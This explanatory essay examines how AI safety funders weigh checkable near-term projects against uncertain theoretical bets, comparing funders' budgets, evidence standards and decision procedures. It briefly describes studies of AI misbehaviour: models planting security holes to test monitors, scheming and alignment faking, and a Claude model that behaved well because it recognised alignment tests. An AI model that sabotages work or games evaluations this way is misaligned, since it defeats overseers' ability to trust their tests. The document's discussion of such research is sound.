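# How funders of AI safety research should weigh measurable near-term work against unmeasurable high-stakes bets

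## The choice funders face

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including harm that neither their developers nor their users intend. The field exists largely because of how companies make these systems. Developers train a model by using software to adjust billions of internal numbers until the model's behaviour scores well on tasks and examples they picked, rather than writing out its aims line by line. A model can score well and still have learned something other than what its developer wanted. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) describes the danger as AI systems that "might pursue goals that no one gave them" and harm people in the process.

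AI safety researchers take several approaches. Some test models for dangerous behaviour or examine the computations inside them. Some design safeguards meant to work even if a model has bad aims. Others look for mathematical theories of how training shapes a model's aims. The philanthropies that fund this research usually also fund related work, such as policy research and courses for newcomers.

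AI safety research needs money before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Funders can find out within a year or two whether some projects worked. For other projects, they may find out only long after spending the money, or never, but a success could matter far more than anything the quicker projects offer. Funders disagree about how to divide a budget between these two kinds of project.

### Who pays

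AI companies spend substantial amounts on safety research on their own models, but Zaremba argues in *Resilience in the age of AI* that this is not enough. He co-founded OpenAI and runs the AI resilience programme at the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company. He thinks AI safety also needs independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely, and alignment science (research on making models do what people intend) that advances the whole field.

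Governments also contribute. The UK AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of more than £27 million, with money from foundations and AI companies. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work.

Much of the independent money comes from philanthropy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, tracks the main donors. Manifund is itself a small funder, and many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses from public information.

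| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | What the 2026 figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) | $409M | $1B | The funder's own projection |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate; the foundation has published no list of its AI resilience grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target in hiring material that Longview has since taken down |
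| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | The most it plans to give, across all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | The funder's own target |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Its main 2026 grant round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected total of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Private communications with Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
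| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Cash left when the fund closed in August 2026, part of it for a successor |

With three smaller funders included, the columns add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are imprecise. Some money is counted twice, because the Long-Term Future Fund is paying out most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, and a few of the 2026 entries are hoped-for amounts. Even so, the field's budget has probably about tripled in a year, and one organisation supplies more than half of it.

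That organisation categorises its spending a little differently in its own accounts. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organisation expects more than $1 billion for 2026, including $352 million committed in August. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts technical research in the narrow sense at $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024.

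Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guesses that only 30 to 60 people in the world have the job of deciding where AI safety funding goes.

### The money that may follow

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, listed its shares on November 19, 2026, and a large amount of that stock is meant for charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three channels for this giving. The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion at the closing price of November 23, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. At $95 a share, employees have pledged stock worth an estimated $23 billion, and Anthropic's matching contributions would add about $53 billion. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83, but those pledges are voluntary and the founders can revoke them.

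Excluding the founders, the total was about $144 billion at the November 23 price of $87.64 a share. It would be roughly $136 billion at the offer price and $156 billion at about $95 a share, where the stock traded early on its first day.

Little of this can reach a research group soon. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, the founders may have to wait up to a year after the listing, and the Public Benefit Fund has announced no timetable. No one knows how much will go to AI safety. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found nonprofits in fields from global health to animal welfare hoping for a share. He also cites a back-of-envelope estimate that the leading US AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the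 AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects a similar figure, roughly $40 billion a year, if both Anthropic and OpenAI list.

Both projections cover every charitable cause, but AI safety is a small field, so even a small share of that money would change it. One per cent of $40 billion is $400 million a year, about what Coefficient Giving spent on the field in 2025. Five per cent, or $2 billion, would exceed everything in the 2026 column above.

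The new money could also fail to arrive. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose something like 80% of their value within two years. A commenter on his draft relayed an AI model's estimate of 10%, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the field's existing donors also have much of their wealth in AI, in which case a crash would shrink both existing and new funding.

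### Two proposals

Suppose a funder is looking at two applications, each for $1 million. Both are invented, as are all the numbers attached to them.

Proposal A would build a test for monitors. A monitor is a program, often an AI model itself, that reviews what another AI model is doing and flags anything that looks wrong. The team would set up 1,000 sessions in which an AI model writes software. In 500 of them, the team would secretly instruct the model to plant a security hole. It would then run a monitor over all 1,000. If the monitor flags 350 of the sabotaged sessions and 10 of the honest ones, it catches 70% of the sabotage with a false-alarm rate of 2%. Eighteen months after making the grant, the funder can see whether the test exists, whether anyone uses it, and how well current monitors do on it.

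Proposal B seeks a theory of when training produces unintended goals. Such a theory would let a developer predict, from the training data and the behaviour it plans to reward, whether a model will end up pursuing something nobody asked for. A handful of researchers would work on this for three years. They would write papers and might prove theorems about very simplified kinds of training, but at the end of the first year they could not show the funder whether those theorems were leading to the theory.

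Funders of AI safety research choose between *measurable work* and *high-stakes bets*. Measurable work is research that a funder can judge against a stated test before the grant ends. A high-stakes bet will probably achieve nothing but would be worth a great deal if it succeeded, and there is no agreed test of its progress along the way.

### Expected value and the next dollar

A common way to compare such different projects is by *expected value*. The funder multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Say A has an 80% chance of producing a usable test, a usable test would do $5 million worth of good, and a failed one would do none. A's expected value is then

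0.80 × $5 million = $4 million.

Say B has a 1% chance of success, and success would be worth $400 million:

0.01 × $400 million = $4 million.

The two expected values are equal by design, but B's is less certain. If A's chance of success is 70% or 90%, its expected value is $3.5 million or $4.5 million. Few people would trust themselves to tell a 0.5% chance of success from a 2% chance, yet B's expected value is $2 million at 0.5% and $8 million at 2%.

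Expected value describes a whole project. A funder with money left over needs to know the *marginal value*, which is the good the next dollar would do. Suppose the team behind A asks for another $250,000 to add more kinds of sabotage to its test, and the addition would do $500,000 worth of good. The marginal value is then $2 per dollar, although the original $1 million returned an average of $4 per dollar.

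The drop from $4 to $2 is an example of *diminishing returns*, which means that each additional dollar spent on one thing tends to achieve less than the one before. The same happens across projects. A first test of monitors might be worth $4 million, a second, partly overlapping test $2 million, and a third only $800,000, which is less than it costs. Theoretical work also has diminishing returns, because a second team that takes the same approach to B's problem will partly repeat the first team's work.

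Coefficient Giving describes its traditional approach as equalising marginal returns, which means shifting money towards whichever of its funds would do more good with the next dollar until the difference disappears. But its chief executive says that many of its best grants were far better than the minimum it would accept, and that staff first had to recruit a founder or, in effect, create the organisation. A funder who only ranks the applications it has already received will not find grants like those. That matters more when budgets triple in a year, because a funder with three times the money and the same list of projects ends up funding weaker ones.

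### Four properties that get mixed up

Proposals A and B differ in at least four ways, and these differences don't have to occur together. Calling A "near-term" and B "long-term" therefore doesn't fully describe how they differ.

The proposals differ in how soon they could be useful. Companies could use A's test on the monitors they run today, while B helps nobody until the theory exists and developers apply it. They also differ in whether anyone can measure progress along the way, and in their range of possible outcomes. A will turn out somewhere between useless and moderately useful, whereas B will most likely yield nothing but might yield something enormous. Finally, they differ in how *legible* they are, meaning how easily an outside decision-maker, such as a funder, an executive or an official, can understand them and find them convincing. "The monitor caught 70%" needs little explanation,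 but the case for B may take an hour at a whiteboard to explain, and a listener without the mathematics has to trust part of it.

Slow work can still be measurable. Vaccines can take decades to develop, but clinical trials give their backers clear milestones, because researchers decide in advance what they will count and how many cases a successful vaccine must prevent. One of the inventors of the R21 malaria vaccine had worked on it as a graduate student. Coefficient Giving paid for its late-stage trials, and health services are now giving it to children. Conversely, quick work can be hard to measure. A project that briefs legislators in the month before a vote is easy to understand, but afterwards nobody can say whether the briefing changed the result.

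In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment theory and rigorous experiments. The grant superficially resembles proposal B at 160 times the price. But Resolution's *Announcing our USD160m grant from Coefficient Giving* maintains that theory has access to more sources of "ground truth" than experiments that chase a better score on some metric. This is presumably because a checker can settle whether a proof is valid, while a model's score on a safety test can rise without the model becoming any safer. The group also does not regard its work as long-term, because it thinks AI far beyond human ability could arrive within a few years.

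Resolution has an obvious interest in describing its research as checkable, and its argument covers only part of the problem. A checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for a real AI model, which is what a funder of proposal B would most like to know. The terms of the grant don't address this. Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base sum, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it turns out to need.

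## What AI safety funders ask to see

A funder's *evidence standard* is what applicants must show, and how convincingly, to get a grant or have one renewed. Almost every AI safety funder asks who will do the research and what they plan to do. Funders differ in how much proof they want, how many people must approve a grant, and whether anyone looks at the results.

Some funders publish little about how they choose grantees. According to Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation takes no applications for AI safety work, while Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and Astralis mostly look for grantees themselves. By Manifund's estimates, these four will supply about a third of the field's funding in 2026. Applicants know more about how the funders below choose.

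### Coefficient Giving's ordinary grants

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, applies the same general rules to AI safety as to its other causes. Its *Hits-Based Giving* explains that staff do not require conventional validation, such as strong evidence or expert agreement that an approach works, because most new research could not provide it. But they try to fund only grantees with "clear goals and legible outputs", and they turn a project down if they aren't sure what success would look like. They favour people with a record of good work, even when the idea is unproven. They also ask how much a project would achieve if it met all its long-term goals, and how much damage it could do if it were badly misguided.

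Proposal A, the test for monitors, easily meets the rule about success. The team behind Proposal B, the theory of unintended goals, can describe the finished theory and promise papers along the way, but can't say what success would look like after one year. Coefficient's wording doesn't settle whether a clear end point is enough, so B's chances probably depend on who investigates it.

Investigators also forecast the odds that a grant will succeed and track those forecasts over time. They compare each grant with a *funding bar*, the lowest expected return per dollar that Coefficient will fund. Suppose the bar were $3 of good per dollar. A and B would clear it, since each has an expected return of $4 per dollar. If B's investigator put its chance of success at 0.5% instead of 1%, B's expected return would drop to $2 per dollar, below the bar.

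Coefficient Giving says it has no inherent preference between safe and risky grants. But it suspects that its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk projects. A riskier proposal may therefore need a higher estimated value than a safer one to get the same funding decision.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a grant usually starts with a staff member rather than an application. A grant investigator finds a promising person or group, talks to them and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If those colleagues agree, the investigator typically spends one to three months investigating, which takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The applicant explains the planned work, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and how they would use different amounts of money. The investigator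 then writes a longer case for a manager and senior leaders, who often decide within two weeks. Outside partners do legal checks before paying, but more than 99.5% of the grants Coefficient has conditionally approved have gone through.

The questions behind that written case are mostly about people and plans. Levine (2019) listed some of the questions staff asked themselves at the time: what need the project would fill, whom they were betting on, whether this was the right grantee, and how large the grant should be and how long it should last.

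Coefficient Giving has since cut steps out of this process. It reports that a typical AI or biosecurity grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Staff recently approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. They approved the grant 12 days after first talking to him. Nobody can gather much evidence about a new institute's research in that time, so the decision must have rested largely on Tsimerman, who has won the Fields Medal, and on his plan.

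After making a grant, Coefficient does not ask for written reports by default, though the law requires them for some grants, including those to individuals. The grant's investigator commonly checks in every six months, by phone or with a form, and asks about progress, difficulties and any doubts raised before approval. Some small grants have no check-ins. If a grantee wants more money, staff investigate again and focus on what the group has done since the last grant.

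### The $40 million call

In 2025 the same funder, still named Open Philanthropy, invited applications for technical research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas. Staff starred the topics they were most eager to fund and put a dagger beside those for which they would have a "high bar". They advised applicants who could choose between topics to avoid those marked with a dagger.

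| Mark | Research areas |
|---|---|
| Star (8 areas) | Inputs that make a model misbehave despite its safeguards; tests of systems that monitor and constrain AI; hidden faults planted to see whether safety training removes them; alternatives to adversarial training (training a model on attacks against it); models that pretend to share their trainers' aims; hidden meanings in models' written reasoning; practical uses of methods that examine a model's internals; estimates of very rare misbehaviour |
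| No mark (10 areas) | Removing dangerous knowledge; whether models have stable values; whether models can hide dangerous behaviour; models that trick human raters; monitoring internal activity; finding the concepts a model represents; simplified models for study; moving more reasoning into plain language; benchmarks for interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings); theory of why training produces some behaviours and not others |
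| Dagger (3 areas) | New model designs that are easier to understand; conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI; new "moonshots" for aligning AI far beyond human ability |

Most of the starred topics involve experiments on current models. Estimating rare misbehaviour needs more theory, because the aim is to calculate the probability of an output too rare to find by sampling. A team could still check its method on rare outputs that sampling can find.

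Proposal A fits a starred topic, testing monitoring systems. Proposal B fits an unstarred topic, under which Open Philanthropy invited theory on why models generalise well or badly and on how likely they are to scheme, meaning hide bad aims from their developers. So B would not have faced the high bar, but it needs three years, and the call expected single projects to last six months to two years.

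Applicants with an entirely new approach to aligning superhuman AI would have had more trouble, because they had to clear the high bar and explain how their approach would avoid or reduce scheming. Yet Open Philanthropy also thought that many current safety techniques will probably break down as AI improves, that lasting ones seem to need fundamental research, and that there was a real chance no existing approach would be good enough. The daggers therefore can't mean that staff thought these topics unimportant.

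Open Philanthropy's staff acknowledged that the list favoured areas their evaluators already knew, and that it was not a ranking of the most important research. They also said that reasoning well about the risks of advanced AI is extremely challenging. They may have set a high bar for conceptual work because they expected to struggle to judge proposals. But that can't explain the high bar for work on more transparent designs. A team had to aim for a model at least as capable as Pythia, a family of small research models, and anyone could have tested the result. Cost or low odds of success may have counted against that topic instead.

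Applicants first sent 300 words, and the funder aimed to reply within two weeks. Those invited to continue then sent a research plan, a timeline, a budget and details of their organisation. These and a short video call were usually enough for a small grant, while larger grants needed more discussion. Grants ranged from about $50,000 to $5 million, and the funder set a higher bar for new organisations.

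Staff said they might ask applicants how their work related to two dangers: AI systems near human level that develop goals of their own, and much more capable systems that defeat today's safeguards. Coefficient Giving's separate AI governance call similarly excludes work that is unlikely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks. Applicants can meet both conditions by arguing that their work is relevant to these risks.

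### Project Tailwind

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened a call for people to start new AI safety organisations. *About Project Tailwind* calls them "philanthropic founders", entrepreneurs who will build something useful that markets won't pay for. A promising candidate submits a proposal covering their track record, abilities and vision, then pitches it to staff in a short meeting. Strong candidates may go straight to the meeting, and staff aim to decide quickly afterwards. The founder needs a convincing *theory of change*, an explanation of how the work would achieve its goal.

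Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three sizes of grant. Pre-seed grants of $200,000 to $2 million give founders 9 to 18 months to develop an idea and find out whether it works. Seed grants of $2 million to $20 million let a team launch and grow over 18 to 36 months. For grants above $20 million, Coefficient expects a direct attempt at a key AI safety problem, a "meaningful likelihood of success", and either an outstanding founding team or a strong track record.

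This resembles *staged funding*, in which a funder pays in instalments and decides before each one whether to continue. Founders can get the early money before they have tested their idea and apply for the next larger amount whenever they are ready, perhaps after three months if one of their ideas has gained traction. In that time, the team behind proposal A could run a 50-session pilot and report the catch rate. The team behind B might have a promising definition and half a proof, and Coefficient would have to decide whether that counts as traction.

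### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a procedure called the S-process, short for "simulation process". The fund's main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Dustin Moskovitz, who also provides much of Coefficient's money, joined as a second donor in 2026.

Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund normally need one supporter before the main round. Everyone who applies is automatically considered for a Speculation Grant, a quick early payment. About 40 people chosen for their judgement can approve these grants, each from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. A Speculation Grant guarantees a place in the main round, and the fund reports that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had one. Evaluators must skim every application in the main round but don't have to study each one in full.

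The evaluation then works as follows, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains:

1. For each applicant, every evaluator draws a curve of marginal value, which usually falls as the grant grows.
2. An algorithm lets the evaluators take turns. On each turn, an evaluator's next slice of money goes wherever that evaluator's own curves show the most value, given what everyone has allocated so far.
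3. The evaluators meet, vote on which applications to discuss, and change their curves if they change their minds. The algorithm recalculates the grants until the last meeting ends.
4. The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators themselves, to show how much value there is in letting each of them direct more money.
5. The donor can adjust the final amounts.

Suppose two evaluators, Ruth and Karl, have $2 million to divide among proposals A, B and C, which each ask for $1 million. C is a course for newcomers to the field. For simplicity, they award money in increments of $500,000, and each evaluator scores how much good a dollar would do in each half of a request.

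| Applicant | Ruth: first half | Ruth: second half | Karl: first half | Karl: second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, monitor test | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| B, theory | 0 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| C, course | 9 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Ruth goes first and gives $500,000 to A. Karl gives $500,000 to B. Ruth then funds the first half of C, which she scores at 9, over the rest of A, which she scores at 8. Karl pays for the rest of B, because he scores it at 7, against 4 for the rest of A and 3 for the rest of C. B gets its full $1 million, and A and C get $500,000 each.

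Ruth thinks B is worthless, but her opinion doesn't reduce its funding. If the two had averaged their scores, B would have received nothing. B's halves average 4 and 3.5, while even the second halves of A and C average 6 and 4.5, so A and C would have split the $2 million.

The donor can change the result by trusting one evaluator more. If Ruth directed $1.5 million and Karl $500,000, Ruth would fund all of A and half of C, and Karl could fund only half of B.

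SFF built the process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. Under this *champion selection*, one convinced evaluator can win money for a project without the others' agreement. This helps proposals like B, whose value most evaluators can't see, but it also means a project can get funded because of one evaluator's bad judgement.

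By 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had added a partial counterweight. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator whose curves average all the real evaluators' curves with equal weight. In the example, if this simulated evaluator had another $500,000 to place after Ruth and Karl's four turns, it would pay for the rest of A. The simulated evaluator adds some money for projects with broad support and leaves the champions' choices alone. An evaluator who objects to someone else's choice can ask for a public mark of disapproval beside the grant, but the mark doesn't block the grant.

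Manifund reports that in 2026 Survival and Flourishing Corp, which helps run the process, did not go ahead with some grants that evaluators had recommended. The company's chief executive said the round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company also asked a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose possible harms were in dispute. In October SFF withdrew another recommendation because of public statements the researcher had made. These checks addressed possible harm and conduct, not whether the research was working.

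By default, SFF requires grantees to release their work openly. Grantees who want more money must apply again, and SFF warns that past funding doesn't guarantee future funding. Different evaluators often review the new application, so a group with a strong supporter one year may have none the next.

Other funders have begun to copy the method. Lightcone Commons, which launched in July 2026, runs a similar process with fifteen confirmed evaluators and hopes to hold monthly rounds.

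### The UK government's reviewers

The UK AI Security Institute used far more reviewers for its Alignment Project, which drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff assessed every application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (presumably, whether anyone could use the results) and the team's ability. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their theories of change, work plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals, and the institute funded 60.

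At least 699 applicants dropped out at the first assessment, and only 41 after the detailed expert review. An applicant who got past the first assessment had about a 60% chance of a grant. So for most applicants, the decision depended on a short early account of the project and the team.

These criteria did not exclude theory. The institute funded mathematicians and economists, including a Stanford team led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli that wants to make the results of AI training easier to predict. Proposal B has a similar aim. But the Stanford team already has a training method, which it plans to test at a meaningful scale to see whether better prediction gives developers more control. Proposal B has no such experiment, so it would probably do worse on feasibility and actionability even if reviewers liked the idea.

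Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and alignment researchers at the UK AI Security Institute can advise the grantees. When it announced the awards, the institute planned to open another round in the summer. Applications are now closed, and the institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

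The UK AI Security Institute's earlier Systemic Safety grants dealt with risks to the institutions and infrastructure that use AI, such as hospitals and banks. Two public research funding bodies ran the review. According to the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, which an expert panel then assessed on merit and potential impact. The institute chose 20 and gave each at most £200,000, so the grants totalled no more than £4 million. Coefficient committed more than that to Tsimerman's institute in 12 days. Using more reviewers may catch more mistakes, but it also means an unusual project has to satisfy many more people.

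### Score averages and single deciders

Until it closed, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) chose which applications to fund by average score. One fund manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold. That threshold was between 2.0 and 2.5 for some years, and 2.9 in 2023.

If three managers had scored proposal B at +5, +2 and +1, its average of 2.67 would have passed earlier but failed in 2023. A project with three scores of +3 would have passed both times. Averaging therefore favours projects that managers agree on, while the S-process favours projects that some managers are enthusiastic about. But because the other managers did not have to score every application, one enthusiastic manager could still sometimes decide the result.

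*Our grantmaking process* describes the same method at an offshoot, the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, with a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. The fund's managers favour applicants with a record of valuable work, but also accept newcomers to AI safety who show other signs of promise. They ask how well a group could use more money instead of assuming that good past work will scale. The Long-Term Future Fund's direct successor, the Transformative AI Fund, typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and plans its first quarterly report before the end of 2026.

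Manifund gives chosen experts, called regrantors, budgets of at least $100,000 each and lets each of them decide alone how to spend the money. They typically make early grants of $5,000 to $50,000. In its plans for that year's programme, Manifund (2025) promised that money could reach a grantee in less than a week. When it launched regranting, Manifund explained that it checks only that a project is legitimate, legal and consistent with Manifund's mission. An applicant has to convince one regrantor, who is responsible for the quality of the grant.

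Most of the scrutiny falls on the regrantor. Manifund looks for "taste, capacity, dealflow", meaning good judgement, enough time, and access to promising projects that others may have missed. It also publishes the reasons for each grant. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000, so a bad grant usually wastes little money.

Manifund (2026) points to a few early successes to show that regranting works. Four regrantors gave the research group Timaeus its initial funding, $143,000, in August 2023. Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution, which then won its $160 million from Coefficient. This shows that the regrantors found a group that a much larger funder later wanted to support, but not whether the group's research has made AI safer.

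Schmidt Sciences, which focuses on academic research, accepts unsolicited proposals only through themed calls. Its three AI safety calls in 2026 covered trustworthy AI, interpretability, and the safety of systems in which several AI agents interact. Awards in the multi-agent call last one to two years and are capped at $300,000 in the lower tier and $1 million in the upper tier. All three calls had closed by November 1, but the foundation had not yet named any winners.

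AI companies mostly offer researchers the use of their products. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. The research must concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Most of the suggested projects have an obvious measurement. For instance, a team could train a model in defensive computer security and measure how much the training also helps attackers. The company also welcomes some theory, including proofs that some kinds of protection are impossible. But credits pay for experiments, so they would be of little use to the researchers behind proposal B, who mainly need salaries.

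Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, has committed $5 million on broader terms. Its awards can pay for researchers' time as well as the use of AI models, but only through institutions in the United States and Britain.

### Evidence about risk itself

These funders require applicants to show that their work is relevant to the danger of an AI catastrophe, and to provide evidence about the team, the plan and the expected outputs. None requires proof that the work will reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Coefficient explains why when it warns Tailwind's founders that they may spend years on an outcome that is "nearly impossible to measure", because nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen.

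Funders estimate a grant's benefit themselves. Coefficient's expected returns, SFF's value curves and the Long-Term Future Fund's scores all include somebody's opinion of how much good the grant would do. Better evidence about a team can improve that opinion. Funders can later check whether the team delivered what it promised, but not, in the same way, whether the world became safer by as much as the evaluator expected.

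This applies even to proposal A. Suppose its test shows that a monitor catches 70% of planted sabotage, and a company then uses that monitor on a million coding sessions. If the company's model attempts sabotage once in every 10,000 sessions, it makes 100 attempts and the monitor catches about 70. The monitor may catch far fewer if real sabotage is subtler than the planted kind, and it prevents nothing if the model never attempts sabotage. The grant pays for a reliable measurement of the catch rate, but the reduction in risk also depends on how often models misbehave, how they do it, and whether companies act on the warnings.

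Thinking Machines comes closest to asking about risk directly. One of its suggested projects would remove hazardous material from a model's training data and then measure whether the model becomes less useful for dangerous tasks. That would be evidence that the hazard is smaller, but not that a catastrophe is less likely. Researchers would produce this evidence with the grant, so they don't need it to apply.

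A and B therefore both depend on an argument that their outputs make the world safer, but A's argument is shorter and a funder can check its first step.

| Funder or programme | What applicants must show | Who decides | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, ordinary grants | Clear goals, legible outputs, a capable team and a good enough expected return | An investigator and, for a typical AI grant, one other person | Check-ins about every six months for most grants; a new investigation before renewal |
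| Coefficient Giving, 2025 call | A relevant project, then a plan and budget; a high bar for three topics | Staff | The same general process |
| Project Tailwind | A strong founder and a convincing theory of change | Staff, after a short pitch | A new decision before any larger grant |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Usually a Speculation Grant, then value in the eyes of at least one evaluator | Evaluators in turns, then the donors | A new application each round; open release of results by default |
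| Alignment Project (closed) | Relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability | Institute staff, expert reviewers and a moderation board | Advice from the institute's researchers |
| Systemic Safety grants (awarded) | Merit and potential impact | Over 150 reviewers, a panel, then the institute | Findings expected within a year |
| Long-Term Future Fund (closed) | Enough expected benefit for a high average score | One investigator and any other managers who scored | A successor that plans quarterly public reports |
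| Schmidt Sciences | A proposal that fits a themed research call | The foundation | Awards of one to two years in its latest call |
| Manifund regranting | A project that convinces one regrantor | The regrantor, after basic checks by Manifund | Public reasons for each grant |
| Thinking Machines Lab | A safety project on open-weight models that needs credits | The company | Results from the experiments themselves |

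## The case for funding work whose results can be checked

Some AI safety researchers think funders should strongly favour projects like A, because a funder can find out whether they worked. A Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of AI models used to aim to reverse-engineer them completely. It now works on problems where it can test its progress, and the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urges more researchers to do the same. The team is "skeptical of ungrounded long-term bets" and writes that basic science without clear milestones "feels like fumbling in the dark".

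Charity evaluators reached a similar position much earlier. GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, would rather have strong evidence that a donation does a lot of good than weak evidence that it does far more. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky defended that preference in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Public funders have to account for taxpayers' money, which gives them another reason to want results they can check.

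These groups argue that feedback corrects researchers' mistakes, that untested estimates tend to be too high, that outsiders can hold a funder to account for results they can see, and that there may not be time for anything slower.

### Feedback catches wrong turns

One argument for testable work is that researchers easily fool themselves into thinking they are making progress. A test with a clear result can show them that they are wrong, so they can change course. Google DeepMind's team also thinks that long-term progress generally breaks down into shorter steps, so researchers can usually find something to test on the way to a distant goal. If these claims are true, testable work makes faster progress for the same effort, even towards a goal 20 years away.

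The team's main example is its own work on sparse autoencoders, which are programs meant to split a model's internal activity into pieces that each match a recognisable concept. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged them by how accurately they could rebuild the original activity from a small number of pieces. The accuracy improved, but nobody knew what the improvement was good for. The researchers learned far more from practical tests. They had expected detectors built from these pieces to work better on unfamiliar data, and mostly they didn't. The programs did help people discover things they weren't looking for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. The team then cut back its work on the method, and doubts it could have made that decision with any confidence without the tests.

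This is good evidence that researchers can catch wrong turns with tests when they have a model to run them on, but it is weaker evidence about proposal B, since a theory of unintended goals may have no practical use to test for years. The team answers that a claim to understand something should imply a prediction. B's researchers could use a half-finished theory to predict which of two ways of training a small model will give it an unintended goal, then train it both ways to check. Google DeepMind might still not be satisfied, because it is wary of very small models, whose quirks may not carry over to large ones.

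Researchers who do experiments also disagree about when testing should start. A project supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic began with a vague question about what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and spent a month or two exploring without a clear goal. The researchers eventually found a pattern in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to the character, and could then test whether strengthening it made the model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind accepts that demanding a test at the outset might have ended the project, but still advises most researchers to stop exploring after a few weeks if they haven't found a test, because few have Lindsey's judgement or his early access to new models. Both approaches reach a test much sooner than B's three years.

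A test can also measure the wrong thing. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well because it recognised them. Researchers then suppressed this recognition by subtracting a pattern from the model's internal activity, and the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind rightly counts this as a success for testable work, because an experiment exposed the problem, but until then the 0% figure was precise and badly misleading.

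In an essay, a Google DeepMind team tells researchers to keep asking how their test might diverge from their real goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review of the essay, objects that the team never explains how anyone would notice the divergence. A rate of exactly zero looked suspicious, but if the same problem had lowered the rate from 8% to 6%, people might have taken it for progress.

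### Why the winning estimate is too high

Suppose a funder is choosing between two projects that each do $5 of good per dollar. The funder's estimates are unbiased but imprecise, so each is equally likely to be $3 or $7. The four possible pairs of estimates (7 and 7, 7 and 3, 3 and 7, 3 and 3) are equally likely. The funder picks the project with the higher estimate, which is $7 in three cases and $3 in one, or $6 on average. That is $1 more than the project will deliver, because picking the higher estimate favours overestimates even when neither estimate is biased.

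*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it is general. The winning estimate is the highest, so it is at least as high as the estimate for the project that is truly best. If estimates are unbiased, the best project's estimate equals its true value on average, and no winner can be worth more than the best project. So the winner's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value, and it is higher when errors help decide which project wins.

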